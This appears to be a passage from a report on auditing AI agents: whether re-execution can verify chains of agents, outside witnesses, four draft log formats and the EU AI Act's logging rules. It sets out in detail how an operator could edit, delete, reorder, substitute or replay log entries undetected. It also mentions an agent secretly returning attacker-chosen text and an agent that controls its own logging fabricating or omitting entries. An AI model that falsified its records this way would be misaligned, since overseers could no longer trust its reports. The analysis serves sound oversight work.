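- Whoever keeps the records doesn't leave any out or change their order.
- Nobody can forge signatures or find two inputs with the same hash.
- To check an agent, a verifier can run the same version of its model on the recorded input.

The theorem is that if re-execution can't check one agent in a chain, nobody can verify that any later agent's output came from a legitimate computation going back to the start. This holds even if re-execution can check each of those later agents perfectly.

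Suppose five agents handle a refund. All of them have valid signatures, but the third uses a model whose answers vary too much to check.

| Agent | Task | Does re-execution confirm its work? | Can a verifier trace its output back to the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads the customer's request | yes | yes |
| 2 | collects the order and the photos of the damage | yes | yes |
| 3 | judges the damage and recommends $4,800 | no | no |
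| 4 | applies the refund rules to the recommendation | yes | no |
| 5 | prepares the payment | yes | no |

Agent 3 may have run a different model from the declared one, or returned a figure that someone gave it. Its signature shows only that it sent $4,800. Re-executing agent 4 shows that it applied the rules correctly to $4,800, but not that $4,800 was the right input. Agent 5 then receives an output that nobody can trace back to the customer, so the same argument applies to it and, by induction, to every later agent in a longer chain.

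One of the paper's tests shows why signatures aren't enough. In a group of five agents, a coordinator and four specialists, the analysis agent had a valid certificate but secretly returned text an attacker had chosen. The certificate and signature checks passed, but re-execution exposed the substitution because the new output had nothing in common with the recorded one.

The theorem covers only what an auditor can establish by re-execution. If the auditor has the photos, a human expert can judge the damage and confirm or reject the $4,800 without knowing how agent 3 arrived at it. The paper suggests placing a human review, trusted hardware or a second execution after any agent that nobody can check. It also recommends using erratic models only at the end of a chain, where no other agent depends on them. But in the refund chain the last agent prepares the payment, so the model that is hardest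 to check would handle the step where an error matters most.

### How well the assumptions fit

The theorem fits best when the agents belong to different companies, such as a shop, a courier and an insurer. Each company has its own signing key and a reason not to sign false records for the others.

The theorem fits the refund shop poorly because it assumes that organizations are honest, and the shop is an organization. If the shop runs all five agents, it holds all five keys and can sign both sides of every exchange. It also keeps the records, so it can leave some out. According to the paper, a missing record breaks the chain just as an uncheckable agent does. If the record of what agent 2 passed to agent 3 is missing, nobody can trace the outputs of agents 3 to 5, even if all three models are perfectly consistent. Re-execution may also be impossible if the provider has withdrawn the model.

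The theorem's negative conclusion about the later agents still holds despite these failures, because a more powerful attacker or a missing record makes verification harder. But the shop loses its assurance about agents 1 and 2, whose outputs count as traceable only if the shop recorded their inputs honestly.

The result can be too pessimistic because it assumes a single chain, while agents often receive inputs from several places. If agent 5 gets the customer's account number directly from agent 1, a verifier can still trace the account number, though not the amount.

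### Outside services as witnesses

Tool calls also create evidence that a conversation does not. When an agent pays a refund, the payment company records it. When it uploads code, the code host records which changes arrived and when, though not whether the tests passed on the operator's machine. A database run by another company may keep its own log of queries. As an agent does more through such services, more of the operator's log could be checked against records kept by others.

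In the refund run, if an outside provider supplies the model, the witnesses are as follows:

| Entry | Outside witness | What the witness can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request for $4,800 | customer | what the harness passed to the model |
| 2. Database call | model provider | that the harness carried out the call |
| 3. Limit of $500 | model provider, for the figure the model received | what the database returned |
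| 4. Approval required | none for the check itself | that the check ran and gave this result |
| 5. Payment of $4,800 | payment company | whether the agent or an employee sent it |
| 6. Human approval | none | who approved, when, or whether anyone did |
| 7. Final message | model provider and customer | that the message was true |

The payment company can't show that the payment broke the shop's rules, because the evidence for that is in entries 3, 4 and 6.

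A separate approval service could fill part of this gap. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives an invented example of a company that requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment. For one email, an authorization server recorded the approval at 10:02:11 and the mail gateway recorded the delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and attachment hash. For another, the only sign of approval was a click in the agent's own chat window. The server had recorded no approval, so the email broke the company's rule. Even a server record doesn't show whether the person understood what they were approving.

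In that example, the approval server and the gateway belong to the same shop as the agent, but other teams run them. That separation is enough if the shop is checking one of its own teams. In a dispute with a customer, the whole shop is under suspicion, so records from another department's approval server are no longer independent evidence.

A witness can also disprove a claim more easily than confirm it. If the approval records are complete and independent, one large refund without an approval disproves the shop's claim that a human approved every large refund. To confirm the claim, an auditor needs to see every large refund, and the payment company can show them all only if the shop uses no other payment company. Giving the agent its own credentials at the payment company would also help, because the company's records would then distinguish the agent's payments from employees' payments.

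A more complete second record can make altered logs much easier to detect. Dai and colleagues recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, as well as the programs that ran. Before the test runs began, they set the rules for comparing this record with the harness's log. The comparison flagged 64 of 66 altered logs and none of 84 unaltered ones. But the researchers had access to this information because they ran the computer on which the agent worked, and an ordinary customer or auditor has no such access.

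## How proposed log formats and the EU AI Act meet the five manipulations

An auditor who can't observe the operator's machines depends on rules about what the operator must record and who else gets a copy. Four proposals from 2026 define log formats for AI agents, and the EU's AI Act will require some AI systems to keep logs.

### Four Internet-Drafts

All four proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the internet standards body IETF. Anyone can submit one. A draft expires within six months unless its author replaces it, and the IETF's standard notice tells readers to cite it only as "work in progress". These four are individual drafts, meaning no IETF working group has adopted them, and nobody has to follow them.

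- Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a general logging format for agents.
- Stone (2026), in *AIVS*, defines a single file containing a log and the program to check it.
- Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, has an independent custodian store the records. SCITT is a general architecture in which an outside service registers signed statements.
- Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, defines small signed entries that anyone can check offline. Sahu calls them receipts, but a program next to the agent signs them, not the service that answered the agent's request.

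| Format | Version | Date | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif's Agent Audit Trail | 01 | August 19, 2026 | February 19, 2027 |
| Stone's AIVS | 01 | September 2026 | March 8, 2027 |
| Emirdag's SCITT profile | 00 | April 13, 2026 | October 15, 2026 |
| Sahu's Agent Action Receipts | 00 | August 2026 | February 17, 2027 |

This version of Emirdag's draft has therefore expired, but the IETF has published the SCITT architecture it builds on as RFC 9943. AIVS is also under discussion in W3C's *Agentic Integrity Verification Specification Community Group*, which Stone co-chairs and which treats the format as a starting point. Sahu lists seven other drafts that chain or sign records of agent actions, including Sharif's and Emirdag's.

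### What an entry contains

An entry in Sharif's format records the agent's identity and version, the time, the type of event, its outcome and the hash of the previous entry. It must not contain raw inputs or outputs, only their hashes. Entry 3 of the refund log would therefore contain a hash of the database's answer, and the $500 figure, if the shop kept it, would be in a separate store that the shop controls.

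AIVS entries contain inputs and outputs, but the hash of an entry covers only seven fields: its number, the session, the type of action, the tool's name, the cost of the action, the time and the previous hash. Stone left the content out on purpose, so that a recorder can shorten long outputs and remove passwords without breaking the chain. The shop can therefore change $500 to $5,000 in entry 3 after the run without recomputing any hash. Yet according to the abstract, a verifier can confirm that every action is "accounted for and unmodified". Stone also recommends storing any JavaScript the agent runs, together with its hash, as proof of what ran. Both would be stored among the inputs, which the chain doesn't protect.

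Emirdag's profile records only "material actions", such as moving money, making a contract, accessing regulated data or taking a decision that affects someone's rights. The refund log's seven entries might shrink to one, for the payment. That entry would contain hashes of the agent's input and the result, and a list of tool calls with a hash of each answer. The human approval is not an action by the agent, so it might appear only in an optional field about authorisation.

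Each entry in Sahu's format records the action, its time and whether it succeeded, and has a free-form field for details. Sahu advises filling that field with identifiers and hashes rather than content, because auditors may share these entries for years.

### Who signs and who stores

Signatures are optional in Sharif's format. The draft defines five trust levels, and at the two lowest the agent may write its own log. From the third level up, a component independent of the agent should write it, such as a gateway that all the agent's traffic passes through. Sharif argues that such a component has no incentive to omit or alter anything. That is reasonable if the worry is a misbehaving agent, but the shop can run both the agent and the gateway, and then the gateway is no more independent than the recorder was. Sharif also suggests that a compliance team or an outside auditor keep a second,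 append-only copy of the log, though only the auditor would be outside the shop.

In AIVS, the operator may sign a hash computed from all the entry hashes. The public key travels in the same file as the log, and nothing in the format links the key to a real company, so a forger can make a new one. The written verification procedure checks the entries' hashes and then the signature, but never compares the signed hash with the entries. A program that followed the steps literally would accept a rewritten log with the old signature still attached.

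Under Emirdag's profile, the operator signs each record and sends it to the custodian, who must have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. The operator has to register its key with the custodian beforehand. The chain hash of record i is

c_i = H(H(p_i) || c_(i-1) || t_i || a)

where p_i is the content, t_i the time of the action and a the agent's identifier. The custodian rejects a record if the previous hash or the sequence number is wrong. Otherwise it stores the record permanently and returns a signed receipt.

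Sahu requires a signature on every entry but doesn't prescribe where the log is kept. Each entry contains a hash of the previous line's exact bytes, so differences in how programs format numbers can't break the chain, though they can still invalidate a signature. Sahu also tells verifiers to get the signer's public key through a channel separate from the log; otherwise, a valid log shows only that somebody's key signed it.

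### Recording before or after the action

Of the four drafts, only Sharif's requires some entries to be logged before the action. If a policy check denies a request or passes it to a human, the recorder must log this before anything happens. In the refund run, that applies to entry 4. For systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, the recorder must also log an entry before every payment or other change to outside data, and a second entry afterwards with the result. A refund agent is probably not high-risk, so the shop could log its payments afterwards and still comply.

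The recorder marks whether an entry was written before the action, and a verifier can't check this from the log alone. For example, Sharif's sample log labels the entry for a sanctions check as written before the check, yet the entry includes the check's duration, 145 milliseconds.

In Emirdag's profile, the operator records an action after it happens, and the profile sets no limit on how long after. The custodian accepts a record only if its capture time is at most 300 seconds before submission, but the operator supplies the capture time. The shop could pay at 14:02, spend an hour inventing a false account, and submit a record with a capture time of 15:02. An auditor who compared the action time with the custodian's admission time would see the delay, but the rules wouldn't require the custodian to refuse the record.

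AIVS and Sahu's format have no rule on when an entry must be written. An AIVS entry includes the action's output, and an entry in Sahu's format records whether the action succeeded, so a recorder can normally complete either entry only after the action. A policy decision can have its own entry. In Sahu's example, one entry records that publishing a software package needs approval, and the next, 12 seconds later, records that a user named Alice approved it.

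### The five falsified refund logs

In this comparison of the formats, the shop holds its own signing keys and recomputes every hash and signature it needs to. It makes the first three changes after an honestly recorded run, when an outside party has already received the final hash of the log or, in Emirdag's profile, the records themselves. The table leaves out the payment company's own records, which would help equally with all four formats.

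| Manipulation | Sharif's Agent Audit Trail | Stone's AIVS | Emirdag's SCITT profile | Sahu's Agent Action Receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit: the payment becomes $480 | only with an outside party | not exposed | only with an outside party | only with an outside party |
| Delete: the policy check disappears | only with an outside party | only with an outside party | not exposed | only with an outside party |
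| Reorder: the approval moves ahead of the payment | only with an outside party | only with an outside party | not exposed | only with an outside party |
| Substitute: the recorder writes $5,000 for $500 | not exposed | not exposed | not exposed | not exposed |
| Process replay: the shop presents the rehearsal | not exposed | not exposed | only with an outside party | not exposed |

No cell says "exposed", because a verifier who has only the log can't detect a rebuilt chain.

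The hashes in AIVS don't cover the inputs, so the edited payment still matches the final hash that the outside party holds. To detect the edit, the party would have to keep a hash of the whole file instead. AIVS can optionally include each file's hash in the next file, but the shop makes all these files and could rebuild them.

Deleting or moving an AIVS entry changes the final hash. However, if two entries have the same tool name and cost, the shop can get the effect of a move by swapping their inputs and outputs and leaving the hashed fields in place. This could happen with browser agents, which AIVS was designed with in mind. If the agent pays by clicking a button on a web page and the recorder also logs the approval as a click, both entries may have the same tool name and cost.

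Emirdag's profile does not detect the deletion or the reordering because the shop never has to register the steps involved. The policy check and the employee's click are probably not material actions. After the payment, the shop can wait for the approval and then register a single record that mentions both. If the shop registered each step separately and in the true order, the custodian's copy would expose a later change.

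The substitution succeeds under every format because each one protects whatever the recorder writes. Sharif's log would contain a correct hash of the false answer. The draft allows, but doesn't require, an outside company to run the gateway between the agent and the database, and that company would record the true answer. Emirdag counts fabricated evidence among the threats the profile addresses and wants the signing key kept in secure hardware. This stops a thief from copying the key, but the shop can still use the hardware to sign a false record.

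Sharif relies partly on random numbers in the entries to counter process replay, and Stone on session numbers and times. A rehearsal also produces genuine values for all of these, so their presence doesn't show that a log came from the live run. Sharif's random numbers would help only if the verifier chose them, but in the draft the recorder chooses them. In Emirdag's profile, the custodian already holds the record of the live payment, so an auditor who asks for everything the agent did that day will find a payment that the shop hasn't mentioned.

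The shop could prevent this by never registering the live payment. Emirdag writes that a gap in the sequence numbers would be evidence of suppression, but an action that the shop drops before numbering it leaves no gap. The shop could also register the live payment under a second agent identifier, since the operator assigns these identifiers and each has a separate chain.

Most of the other cells that depend on an outside party would also change to "not exposed" if the shop falsified the log during the run. In the drafts, Stone concedes that an agent in control of its own logging can build a fraudulent but consistent chain from the start. Sahu writes that unrecorded actions leave no trace and that the end of a log can go missing unnoticed, and rejects the claim that such a log shows everything an agent did. Sharif admits that an agent that records itself could omit entries.

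### Deletion for privacy reasons

Sharif's format lets an operator erase personal data at a customer's request, and a dishonest operator could use the same procedure to hide an entry's content, though the removal would be visible. The operator replaces the entry with a "tombstone", which keeps the entry's place in the chain and stores the hash of the original. The next entry no longer matches the content before it, so the verifier compares it with the stored hash instead and accepts the break.

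The shop could replace entry 4 in this way and cite a request from the customer. The final hash would still match the outside party's copy, since the later entries haven't changed. The auditor would see that an entry is missing and the reason the shop gave, but not that the policy check had required approval. The tombstone also states the original event's type, but the shop writes that too. The auditor could ask the customer whether they made the request.

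### A file that verifies itself, or an independent custodian

The formats also differ in what an auditor needs to obtain from someone other than the shop. Suppose the shop deletes the policy check, recomputes the chain and exports a new AIVS file. The auditor opens it on an offline computer and runs the included program, which reports that the proof is "intact and unmodified". The log, the public key and the program all came from the shop, which could have altered the program to approve any log. Stone offers a separately distributed copy of the program for companies that don't let staff run bundled programs. The shop can't rig that copy, but the copy would still accept the rebuilt log.

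With Emirdag's custodian, the auditor can compare the shop's version with a copy that left the shop's control at the time. The auditor doesn't need the shop's cooperation, which matters if the shop has gone bankrupt or stopped answering. An honest custodian also prevents equivocation, because everyone sees the same chain.

Emirdag acknowledges that the custodian and the operator can fabricate, suppress or change evidence undetected if they collude, and that the guarantees are void if one organization plays both roles. The custodian also learns when and how often the agent acts, even without reading the content of the records. An agent's records have to queue, because each needs the hash of the previous one.

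Sahu argues that some organizations have no network connection to a custodian, and that an auditor may not be able to trust the custodian anyway. This justifies making offline checks possible, but it is a weak reason to rely on them in a dispute with the operator. Offline checks can be combined with a custodian. Sahu recommends depositing a signed statement with the chain's identity, the number of entries and the latest hash, and leaves the details to a later version. Stone suggests registering AIVS files with a SCITT service, which would work for the refund shop if the service recorded a hash of the whole file.

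### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI built into products such as medical devices. An agent that only processes refunds is probably not high-risk. If the shop also used it to decide which customers may buy on credit, it might be.

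According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a page with the Act's text, a high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The Act does not require it to record every event. Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping*, an unofficial copy, gives the three purposes that the recorded events must serve:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
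- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market
- helping the deployer monitor its operation

The provider is the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, and the deployer is the organization that uses it. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 12(3) adds a minimum list of what the log must record, including the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

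Article 19, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6), as adopted in 2024, sets the same minimum for logs under deployers' control. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

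Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act don't require logs to be protected from the operator. They don't mention hashes, signatures, append-only storage or an outside copy, and they leave the logs with the companies whose conduct the logs describe. An ordinary file that the company can edit would satisfy them. A company that falsifies its log may break other laws, as Cruise did in the United States with its false crash report, but someone has to discover the falsification before those laws can be enforced.

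Some of the drafts make the Act sound stricter than it is. Emirdag sums up Article 12 as "tamper-resistant logging", which the article doesn't require. Sharif writes that Article 12(2) requires logging to conform to recognized standards, but the paragraph contains only the three purposes above. Stone claims that AIVS satisfies the "content requirements" of Article 19, which is about keeping logs and doesn't say what they must contain. Sahu notes more accurately that the Act requires automatic recording but prescribes no format that protects the records.

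### When the duties apply

The logging duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but they do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. The amendment is dated July 8 and appeared in the Official Journal on July 24. The National Law Review reports that it entered into force on July 27.

Leaseurope, a European trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates for high-risk systems:

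- December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems, such as one that assesses creditworthiness
- August 2, 2028, for systems embedded in products

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Sharif's draft appeared almost four weeks after the amendment was published but still gives August 2026 as the starting date.

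### Other standards on AI logging

The Act allows technical standards to fill in the details. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the duties that standard covers. Sharif lists one candidate, prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard that deals with transparency.

The most relevant international standard is ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging. In August 2026, Sahu listed it as a final draft, normally the last stage before publication. It specifies an information model for logs, but Sahu notes that it doesn't prescribe a common record format with integrity protection. Sharif's draft cites ISO/IEC 24970 as a 2023 standard on AI life cycle processes, apparently by mistake, so its explanation of how the Agent Audit Trail meets the standard is unreliable.

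ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how organizations should manage AI, is already in force. According to Stone, it requires organizations to log events but does not define a structure for the log.
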